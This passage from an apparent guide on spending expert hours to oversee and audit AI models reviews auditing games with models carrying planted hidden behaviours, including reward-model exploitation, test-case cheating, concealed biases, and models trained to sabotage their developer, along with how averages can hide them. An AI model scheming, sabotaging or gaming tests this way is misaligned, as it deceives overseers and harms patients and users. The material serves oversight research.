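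After the game, Marks and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They used the first team's winning prompt as a query in a search that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The search needed no access to the model, and it ranked a relevant document 20th. Only one document in 10,000 was relevant, so reading the collection at random would have been impractical.

Autoencoders succeeded in some cases where this search failed. An auditor who had only a reply that put chocolate in a recipe could use them to find a feature for reward-model errors. They also worked without a suspicious reply. On the marker that opens the assistant's turn, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. At the first team's pace of about 200 features in 90 minutes, reading all 83 would take less than 40 minutes. But the researchers already knew the answer, and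 an auditor who didn't might not think to check that marker.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Using an autoencoder that had not been trained on the fictional documents, they found a feature that was active when the model showed the planted habits. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text. They did not run the auditing game with this model, so they could not say whether an auditor would have recognized that the feature was important.

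### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Each behavior appeared in four versions of a model, making 56 versions in total.

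The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess described the hidden behavior. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. These figures measure AI effort, not human hours.

| Tools | Runs that found the behavior |
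|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best tool that uses only outputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to activations meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

With the best tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the model under investigation continued each one as plain text, and the investigator received the whole collection. The investigator did no better than with chat alone when it had to write the openings itself, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the helper's work.

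Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models that best resisted questioning, the same tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points.

Even where access to a model's internals helped, tools that used only its outputs often helped more. With one model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 using either of two outputs-only tools.

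### Why useful evidence may not help

A tool helps only if the investigator uses it, notices the relevant result and draws the right conclusion. Suppose a tool reveals a behavior nine times in ten when used. If the investigator uses it in a third of its runs and interprets the result correctly two-thirds of the time, the tool helps in only 0.9 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 20% of runs.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues saw failures at each of these points. The investigator never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the investigator could choose the opening words of a reply, it often picked words that the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned little.

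Some tools led the investigator away from the answer. When it read summaries of earlier conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and many of its questions followed ideas from the summaries. The change meant to increase honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads. Human auditors can waste time in the same way. In Anthropic's game, some teams looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers that the model kept mentioning, but mentioning them was only another planted habit.

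The last step, from evidence to conclusion, can be the hardest. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible task. A pharmacist who saw a kidney feature could make the same mistake by asking the assistant general questions about kidneys instead of checking what dose it gives at an eGFR of 25.

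Whether internals help also depends on the failure. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) reports an experiment with medical models that each had one of three planted biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving low doses to Asian patients. An AI auditor studied 163 such models three times each, and another model scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

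All three tools that used the model's internals improved the score on the race bias. On the age bias, changing activations to increase honesty lowered the score by 0.21. Each use of a tool took two of the auditor's 15 turns, so even when a tool revealed nothing, the auditor had fewer turns for questions.

Auditors who used only outputs did much better when the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). So the pharmacist should read the assistant's written reasoning before anyone examines its activations. If she finds "normal adult dose" there and nothing about the kidneys, she has a lead within minutes. If the reasoning looks sound but the dose is still wrong, there is a stronger case for examining the activations.

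### Auditing without the training data

The fourth team in Anthropic's game had no access to the training data, and outside auditors usually won't either. Even developers may find nothing in the data if the cause is spread across millions of examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model to test whether descriptions of its activations could replace the data. Their auditor was an AI agent, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model knowingly exploited errors in reward models.

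Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of runs when it had a natural language autoencoder but no training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known errors in reward models. The autoencoder's training text included none of the fictional documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on them.

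The improvement is large, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. An AI agent can easily try again. If each run had an independent 12% chance of succeeding, 18 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But about 16 of the 18 reports would be wrong, and an expert might have to check them all to find a correct one. At half an hour per report, that would take her nine hours.

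The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model picked up individual habits, such as the chocolate, but never their common cause. The tool mainly helped the agent connect habits already found and did not help it find many more.

An agent could still find the fault more easily from the training data if it searched the right part. When it had only the early training text, which contained the fictional documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. It did worse when it had all of the training data, because it expected the fault to come from later training and searched mainly there. Descriptions of activations helped the agent when it had all of the data, but not when it had only the early text.

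### Editing internals

Reading an activation can suggest a cause, but changing it tests whether the cause affects the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing descriptions. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the previous line mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, along with the related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then added the difference to the model's own activation:

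new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

The fraction Δ/‖Δ‖ gives the direction of the change, and α sets its size relative to the original activation. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

In another test, the instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not name the kind of number the model then produced. But the original behavior was fragile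 and did not recur in the public version of the model.

The pharmacist's engineer could change "severe kidney disease" to "healthy kidneys" in the same way. If the recommended dose stays the same, she could check that the edit took effect by asking the edited model whether the patient's kidneys are healthy.

Edits can also repair a model without new labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. A person inspected the features it used and switched off those that had nothing to do with the job. This made the classifier much more accurate on biographies where gender and profession were not linked. The main experiment used a very small language model, and it is now mostly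 of historical interest.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the edit during training. They studied models that learn to write insecure code and then start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that stood for unwanted concepts, and removed them at each training step:

new activation = h − (h · v) v

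Here v is an unwanted direction with length 1, and h · v measures how much of it the activation h contains. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing that direction from h leaves (0, 4). The model has to learn the task without using that direction. This reduced harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training examples or hurting performance on the task.

Neither experiment compared an hour spent judging features with an hour spent labeling. Edits look most attractive when the right labels are hard to get. If every good reply in the hospital's data is also long, an engineer could try to remove the direction that represents length. But the pairs suggested earlier, each with a long, wrong reply and a short, correct one, need no special tools and are easier to check.

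### Current priorities

Developers have moved toward practical uses of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies models' internals, described a shift from reverse-engineering models to solving immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long tried to explain models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

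Part of the reason is that written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The medical experiment suggests that this matters, because auditors who relied on outputs did worst when the written reasoning left out the bias. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. A hospital should be at least as cautious and have the pharmacist use fresh replies to confirm any finding from activations before she acts on it.

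## Letting AI sort the material before a person reads it

The pharmacist runs out of hours mainly because she has so much to read. An AI model can read all of it first and leave her to check its work and decide:

| Use of her time | What AI can do first | What she still does |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Labels the clear cases and flags the doubtful ones | Judges the flagged replies and a few of the others |
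| Critiques | Drafts a comment on each flagged reply | Checks that the comment names the real fault |
| Diagnosis | Counts where mistakes concentrate and lists possible causes | Strikes out implausible causes and judges the replies from each test |
| Audit of internals | Picks out the few features or tokens worth reading | Decides what they mean medically and checks fresh replies |

The effect on labeling is the easiest to calculate:

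minutes per mistake found = minutes per reply / share of the replies she reads that contain the mistake

At two minutes per reply, she needs an average of 100 minutes to find one example of a mistake that appears in 2% of replies. Suppose an AI screener flags 90% of the replies with the mistake and 5% of the others (both figures are invented). Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 180 of the 200 with the mistake and 490 good ones. She can read all 670 in about 22 hours, or 7.4 minutes per mistake found. On the halving curve from the break-even example, those 180 examples would remove 46% of the problem, about as much as 40 hours of diagnosis would.

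The time the expert needs depends largely on the number of false alarms. If the screener flagged 20% of the good replies, she would need 71 hours to find the same 180 mistakes.

The 20 mistakes the screener missed are harder to deal with because they make up only 0.2% of the replies it passed. She would have to read about 1,400 of those replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It is much quicker to run the screener on mistakes she has already found and count how many it flags. But that tests only the kinds of mistake she knows about, so she should still read some replies at random.

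AI may save less time on diagnosis. A model can list fifty possible causes in a minute, but somebody has to test them. Similarly, an expert would have to check the mostly wrong reports of an AI investigator with internal tools.

### Finding the labels that AI got wrong

AI labels are cheap, so the best use of a person may be to correct the wrong ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find them:

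1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices.
3. For each pair, a program subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one, then sorts the pairs by the result.
4. People judge pairs near the bottom of the list. At the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most strongly with GPT-4o, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
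5. A new reward model trains on the people's choices, each counted several times, and on the AI labels nearer the top. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between.
6. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole collection.

The third step works because a reward model learns the pattern behind most of the labels. If GPT-4o usually picks replies that use the eGFR but once picks a polished reply that ignores it, that pair will probably fall to the bottom. But if it always overlooks the eGFR, its wrong labels fit the pattern and stay near the top. To guard against this, people also judge a sample of pairs from the top, less than 0.1% of the data.

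The researchers used two public collections, one of chats and one of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared the method with GPT-4o's labels alone, with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, and with human labels on every pair. These figures show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before this training:

| Labels used in training | Chats | Summaries |
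|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method used human labels for 6% of the chats and 7% of the summaries. At two minutes per pair, labeling 6% of the 161,000 pairs of chats would take about 320 hours, compared with 5,400 hours for all of them. In a separate test, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on chats from 75.0% to 87.7%, but only to 75.8% when the human labels were simply added, counting once each, and the doubtful AI labels stayed in.

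The "human" answers in this experiment were labels already stored in the collections, not new judgments by people. The researchers thought many of these labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them, reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% of the chats and 20% of the summaries) and treated the result as correct. This probably favors a method that uses a reward model to look for errors. The selected pairs are also likely to be hard, so 6% of the labels could easily take more than 6% of the labeling time.

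Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting which answers to critique, but they used a handful of critiques to build prompts, while *RLTHF* used thousands of corrected labels for training.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a similar approach at Google Ads. A model labels every ad as, for example, clickbait or harmless. A program then finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. A model with 3.25 billion parameters trained on 250 to 450 expert-labeled ads agreed with experts better than one trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. Its agreement scores on two tasks were 0.56 and 0.38, compared with 0.36 and 0.23, where 0 means chance agreement. A model about half that size gained almost nothing.

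The crowdworkers often disagreed with the experts, so better labels, rather than better selection, may explain much of this gain. A comparison with expert labels on randomly chosen ads would separate the two effects.

### How an average can hide the worst cases

AI can also write the material it sorts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested how well Anthropic's audits of new models divide the work between an AI agent and a person. They prepared five models, training three of them to sabotage the company's work. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks, scored and summarized each one, and wrote a report on each model with its average scores.

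The reports and averages exposed only one of the three bad models. A researcher who didn't know which models were bad then read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behavior and classified all five models correctly within two hours. To read every transcript in that time, he would have had to spend less than four seconds on each.

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored and summarized individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of these scores and summaries. All five models, including the two good ones, also misbehaved in scattered ways unrelated to sabotage.

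Suppose an agent scores 400 transcripts from each of two models on a scale of 1 to 10. Both models average about 3, with a standard deviation of 2. If four of the second model's transcripts score 10 instead of 3, its average rises by 4 × 7 / 400 = 0.07. Chance alone typically moves an average of 400 such scores by 0.1, so nobody would notice the rise, but a person who sorted the transcripts by score would see the four immediately.

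The pharmacist should therefore ask for the twenty worst replies in full and treat a summary of the week as optional. An average is still the right measure for a common fault, such as rambling.

The audit had a single human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. Someone with less experience might have taken longer or missed more. The bad models also did not try to hide, and some stated their intentions outright, which makes a transcript easy to score and judge. A model that misbehaved subtly might never reach the top of the list. However, the good models in the test behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. If the bad models had been compared with a released model, the averages would have been enough to identify all three without a person.

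### Oversight assistants

Some researchers want to train AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the research lab Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) describes two such tools. Docent uses a large collection of transcripts to turn a loose description of a behavior, such as flattery, into a detailed rubric for recognizing it. Experts can then correct the rubric. The lab's investigator agents search for situations in which a model shows a given behavior, including situations too rare to turn up in ordinary testing.

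The main argument for these oversight assistants is that a failure is often hard to find but easy to confirm. The pharmacist might need days to find the one dangerous reply among 10,000, but she can confirm it in two minutes. Developers can therefore reward an assistant for each confirmed failure and train it on huge amounts of data, as they do with mathematics and code. The assistant could become very good at finding failures without being better than other models at anything else.

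I find this convincing for failures like the metformin mistake, but some failures are hard to confirm even when someone points to them. A subtly misleading research plan might fool both the assistant and the expert who reads it. Experts also can't learn what the assistant missed by confirming what it found.

If developers train a model against the assistant's verdicts, the model may learn to produce faults that the assistant can't detect, which is another case of over-optimization. Developers can reduce this risk by using the assistant only to find failures and then repairing the causes, but they give up the thousands of easily obtained training signals that made the assistant attractive.

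### Which cases to give to people

AI judges are already more accurate than typical human raters on many tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives several reasons to keep people involved anyway. People and AI make different mistakes, so a model that learns to fool one may not fool the other. Human values change, and only people can confirm what they want in a new situation. An AI judge might also deliberately distort its ratings.

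Even if an AI were good enough to predict what people would say, developers would still need some fresh human judgments to check whether the predictions were right.

Jain and colleagues tested whether combining AI and human raters works better than using either alone. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers 50 times, and the researchers took the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or less, they used the majority verdict of human raters instead. On these 280 sentences, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

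Two studies had less success. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, covered knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | People and AI, divided by confidence |
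|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average, 0.3 points below the better of the two |

In the last study, the people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. Dividing cases by confidence helps only if low confidence is a reliable sign of the AI's errors. The pharmacist can check this by rating fifty replies on which the AI was confident and fifty on which it wasn't.

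Besides improving accuracy, this approach would have left the DeepMind raters only 15% of the sentences to judge, which is its main attraction when experts are scarce. But the raters completed only about 14 ratings an hour on sentences where the AI was less confident, compared with about 25 on the full set, although most of them also had AI material to read by then. At those speeds, judging 15% of the sentences would take about 26% of the time needed for the full set.

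### When people trust the help too much

AI can also help with the cases that do reach a person, but the form of help matters. On the 280 hard sentences, Jain and colleagues compared individual raters who saw different parts of the fact-checker's output:

| What the rater saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
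| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Using the majority verdicts of raters who had this help raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that rise may come from practice, since raters in a later round reached 90.3% without any help. In that later round, the evidence no longer made a difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

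In the study by Shi and colleagues, people saw three possible answers from an AI, each with reasons. On questions that the AI got wrong on its own, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. Accuracy was higher with help on questions the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that people with help caught far fewer of the AI's errors, and catching errors is the reason for involving them. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Taking longer did not reliably make people more accurate.

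Most of these raters were not specialists, but experts have the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. In another, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A pharmacist may likewise check a reply less carefully when the AI has not flagged it.

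Sánchez also describes the best evidence that sorting by AI can work. In a randomized Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it. The AI marked findings that a radiologist could check by looking at the image.

AI help that is easy to check also improved legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an assistant that cited its sources were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and, depending on the legal requirement, 24–34% faster.

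The time saved depends on the length of the material and the quality of the AI's help. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that by the third round of questions, a helpful AI saved people 37% of their time on long videos and 15% on short ones. A misleading AI saved them 24% on long videos but made them slightly slower on short ones.

AI suggestions may not save time on short judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in conversation excerpts. In the main experiment, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without AI suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful may explain the increase. People also adopted many of the suggestions. When the researchers used the labels made with suggestions as an answer key, the AI appeared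 more accurate than when they used labels people had made alone.

The pharmacist therefore has to make her test ratings herself, before she sees any AI verdict. For other replies, the assistant could show her the kidney result and the relevant line of the drug's label, then reveal its verdict only after she has recorded hers. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this order but haven't tried it. AI-drafted critiques carry the same risk, because a fluent comment about tone could draw her attention away from the dose.

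She should also keep judging some replies without any help. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

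### Several short reviews instead of one long one

If the hospital has other pharmacists, they can share the reading, but for simple verdicts this takes a lot of extra time. In the DeepMind study, taking the majority verdict of about five or six raters raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% but took more than five times as many hours.

Splitting review time among several people looks more promising when the job is to find flaws, because only one of them needs to spot a flaw. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw in 30 minutes but only a 30% chance in 90 minutes, because people tend to keep following their first idea. If three people work separately for 30 minutes each and their chances are independent, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one finds it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and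 colleagues, 2026) found that two reviewers' reports together identified more flaws than one report. But the second reviewer doubled the hours, so this doesn't show that several short reviews beat one long one. The score also credited every correct finding without penalizing wrong ones.

In practice, someone has to decide which findings are correct without an answer key. If three ward pharmacists each report five suspected flaws and the senior pharmacist needs four minutes to check each one, she spends an hour checking. AI can merge duplicates and attach the relevant passage to each report before she starts. Each reviewer also has to learn the case from the beginning, so splitting the work among several people makes less sense for a 156-step agent run than for a batch of short replies.

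## How to divide a fixed budget of hours

Suppose the hospital gives its senior pharmacist 100 hours to improve the assistant. Here is one way to spend them. The hospital's figures are all invented, so a real team would have to use its own.

| Use | Hours | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15 | Reads 300 replies and counts each type of failure |
| Labels | 20 | Rates replies for rambling, a common failure |
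| Diagnosis | 30 | Helps find the cause of the kidney mistake, a rare failure |
| Audit | 20 | Looks into a suspected bias toward one company's drugs |
| Fresh labels | 15 | Rates 450 new replies to test the fixes |

She sets aside the first 15 hours and the last 15 before she knows what is wrong. How she divides the 70 hours in between depends on the sample. The table includes only her time, and engineers and AI models may work much longer.

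In this plan, she spends one to three minutes on each reply she rates. For comparison, *onPanda* (2026), which describes a tool for correcting a model's output token by token, reports median session times of 1.65 minutes for tasks with images, 1.93 minutes for audio and 31 minutes for agent tasks. At 31 minutes each, 100 hours would cover only about 190 sessions.

Planning with the median time can also underestimate the hours needed. At the median of 1.65 minutes each, the 25,596 image sessions would have taken about 700 hours, but the recorded total was 3,557 hours, presumably because a minority of sessions took far longer. The pharmacist should time her first thirty ratings and plan with the mean.

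### What 300 random replies can show

She allows three minutes per reply in the sample, two to judge it and one to note what kind of failure it contains. The replies have to come at random from everything the assistant wrote that week. If she started from colleagues' complaints, she would learn which failures annoy people, but not how common they are. Suppose she finds this:

| Failure | Replies out of 300 | Rate in the sample | Likely true rate (95% confidence) |
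|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 60 | 20% | 16–25% |
| Kidney mistake | 6 | 2% | 0.7–4.3% |
| Open promotion of one company's drugs | 0 | 0% | Up to 1% |

The last row is based on the chance that n independent replies contain no failures, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if failures occur at rate r. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. With 300 replies, 3/n is 1%, so finding no failures is still consistent with one bad reply in every hundred, or 100 a week at this hospital.

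Finding rarer failures takes far larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public safety tests. If a model gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand prompts, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Reviewing the replies at two minutes each would use up the pharmacist's 100 hours.

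Some failures are much rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of a rate that ordinary sampling won't reveal. To rule out that rate by the 3/n rule, she would have to read three million clean replies, which would take 100,000 hours.

The rule also assumes that she recognizes the failure when she sees it. If she overlooks half of the bad replies, the true rate could still be as high as 2% after a clean sample of 300. If she can't recognize the failure in any single reply, the sample puts no upper limit on the rate.

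### A common failure and a rare one

Rambling is easy to recognize, so she can rate a reply for it in one minute. In 20 hours she rates 1,200 replies, of which about 240 ramble. On the halving curve from the break-even example, labeling removes

f = 1 − 2^(−240/200) ≈ 56%

of the problem. Suppose that rambling has ten equal causes, and that 20 hours of diagnosis have an even chance of finding one of them. As in the earlier example with ten causes, diagnosis then removes only 0.5 × 0.9 / 10 = 4.5% on average. Labeling is much the better choice. It would still win if there were only one cause, because diagnosis would then remove 45%.

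All six examples of the kidney mistake, however, came from the tablets that doctors use on the wards, which produce 40% of the assistant's replies. If the device made no difference, all six would come from tablets only 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). The pattern is a good lead, though a weaker one if she tried many ways of grouping the replies before she saw it. If she tried twenty groupings, each with the same 0.4% chance of showing such a pattern by luck, at least one would show it about 8% of the time.

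The tablets have their own prompt, which includes the line asking for short answers. But ward doctors may simply ask more questions about patients with failing kidneys, so the prompt is far from certain to be the cause. The team estimates its chances as follows:

| Suspected cause | Hours of her time to check | Chance that it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet prompt | 2 | 25% |
| The reward model | 8 | 5% |
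| The training examples | 20 | 10% |
| Something not on the list | – | 60% |

The three checks take 30 hours and have a 40% chance of finding the cause. If the fix removes 90% of the mistakes, diagnosis removes 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of them on average. In the same 30 hours she could rate 900 random replies, but only about 18 would contain the mistake, and labeling would remove 6% of the mistakes. If she rated only replies from tablets, 5% would contain the mistake and labeling would remove 14%.

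The break-even rule tells her how to treat each failure, but to divide her hours between failures she also has to decide how much each one matters. With 10,000 replies a week, her 20 hours of labeling prevent about 1,130 rambling replies a week, or 56 per hour of her time. Her 30 hours of diagnosis prevent an average of 72 kidney mistakes a week, or 2.4 per hour. Diagnosis is therefore the better use of her time only if she considers one kidney mistake worse than about 24 rambling replies. She almost certainly does, because a rambling reply wastes a minute, while a wrong dose can put a patient in intensive care.

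### A suspicion that ratings cannot settle

Suppose the pharmacist learns that much of the assistant's training material came from a single drug company. She suspects that the assistant tends to recommend that company's drug when another is equally good. Each such reply would be medically sound, so she would approve it.

The break-even rule is hard to apply here because nobody can estimate its terms:

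- Ordinary ratings would remove close to none of the bias, so f is near zero. But f would also be near zero if there were no bias to remove.
- The chance of success, p, now depends on whether the bias exists and on whether an audit would find it if it did. The known success rates come from models in which researchers had planted a fault.
- The share that a fix would remove, g, depends on a cause that nobody has found.

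She can still work out what she would give up by running the audit. Spending its 20 hours on more labels for rambling would prevent about another 490 rambling replies a week. She has to judge whether settling the suspicion is worth that much.

An audit that finds nothing may be weak evidence that a bias is absent. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the bias exists. If the audit would detect a real bias half the time, a clean result lowers her estimate to 11%. If it would detect one a tenth of the time, her estimate falls only to 18%.

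She should begin with the cheapest evidence:

1. Engineers search the training data for the company and its products, and she reads the most suspicious passages (5 hours).
2. She lists pairs of drugs that are equally suitable for a given patient. An AI model puts the questions to the assistant and counts its choices (5 hours).
3. If the suspicion remains, she and an engineer examine activations at the point where the assistant names a drug (5 hours).
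4. She tests whatever fix follows (5 hours).

Training data comes first because all three successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game found their answer there, using between 1.5 and 31 researcher-hours. Counting the assistant's choices takes hardly any expert time once she has approved the pairs. If the assistant recommended the company's drug in 240 of 400 independent questions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. She would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as the company's drug being more familiar or easier to take.

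If the supplier refuses to share the training data, the first five hours go to counting the choices. The audit is then less likely to find the cause, but it can still show whether the bias exists.

### What the last fifteen hours buy

The pharmacist uses the final 450 ratings for two purposes. Ten hours go to rating 300 new, randomly chosen replies. If rambling has fallen from 20% to about 9%, a sample of this size will show it clearly. It will also show whether a fix has caused a new kind of failure, which nobody would think to search for.

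The sample is less useful for the kidney mistake. If none of the 300 replies contains it, the true rate may still be as high as 1%, which is the hospital's limit. She spends the other five hours on 150 new questions about patients with a low eGFR, using drugs that played no part in the diagnosis. If half of such questions used to produce the mistake, and the overall rate was 2%, they must make up about 4% of all questions. Finding no mistakes in the 150 replies would limit the rate on such questions to 2%, and the overall rate to 4% × 2% = 0.08%. This holds only if the new questions resemble the real ones and the mistake doesn't occur on other kinds of question.

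Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested a general form of this method on multiple-choice questions. They grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's result by the group's size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it is only used to form the groups.

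With 200 labels, a plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Dividing the labels among groups lowered the error slightly, to 2.5 points, when larger groups got more labels, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

An AI judge could rate many more replies, but the pharmacist would have to measure its errors first. If the judge accepts a share s of the good replies and a share b of the bad ones, then

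true share of good replies = (share accepted − b) / (s − b)

Suppose an automated grader accepts 95% of good replies, 40% of bad ones and 90% of replies overall. The true share of good replies is (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 91%. But by Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring the first two rates precisely enough would take the expert more than twice as many labels as measuring the share of good replies directly.

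An AI judge is more useful for finding failures than for measuring how many remain. On a text-only test, using an AI judge would have saved human labels in only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, and on a test with images it would have saved them in none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

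### Which assumptions change the plan

The choice to diagnose the kidney mistake depends on several guesses. Here is what happens when one of them changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Removed by 30 hours of labels | Removed by 30 hours of diagnosis | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 36% | Diagnosis |
| Half of the rated replies contain the mistake | 79% | 36% | Labels |
| The chance of finding the cause is 5% instead of 40% | 6% | 4.5% | Labels |
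| On new drugs, the fix removes 10% of the mistakes instead of 90% | 6% | 4% | Labels |

How easily engineers can collect failures makes the largest difference, and the hospital can change this assumption more easily than the others. The plan assumes that privacy rules stop engineers from searching patients' conversations. If the hospital let them pull every question that mentions a low eGFR, labels would become more than twice as effective as diagnosis. The pharmacist should ask for this permission before she starts the 30 hours.

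Engineers could also write such questions themselves, but the questions would have to vary as much as real ones, because the model learns little from reworded copies of a few cases.

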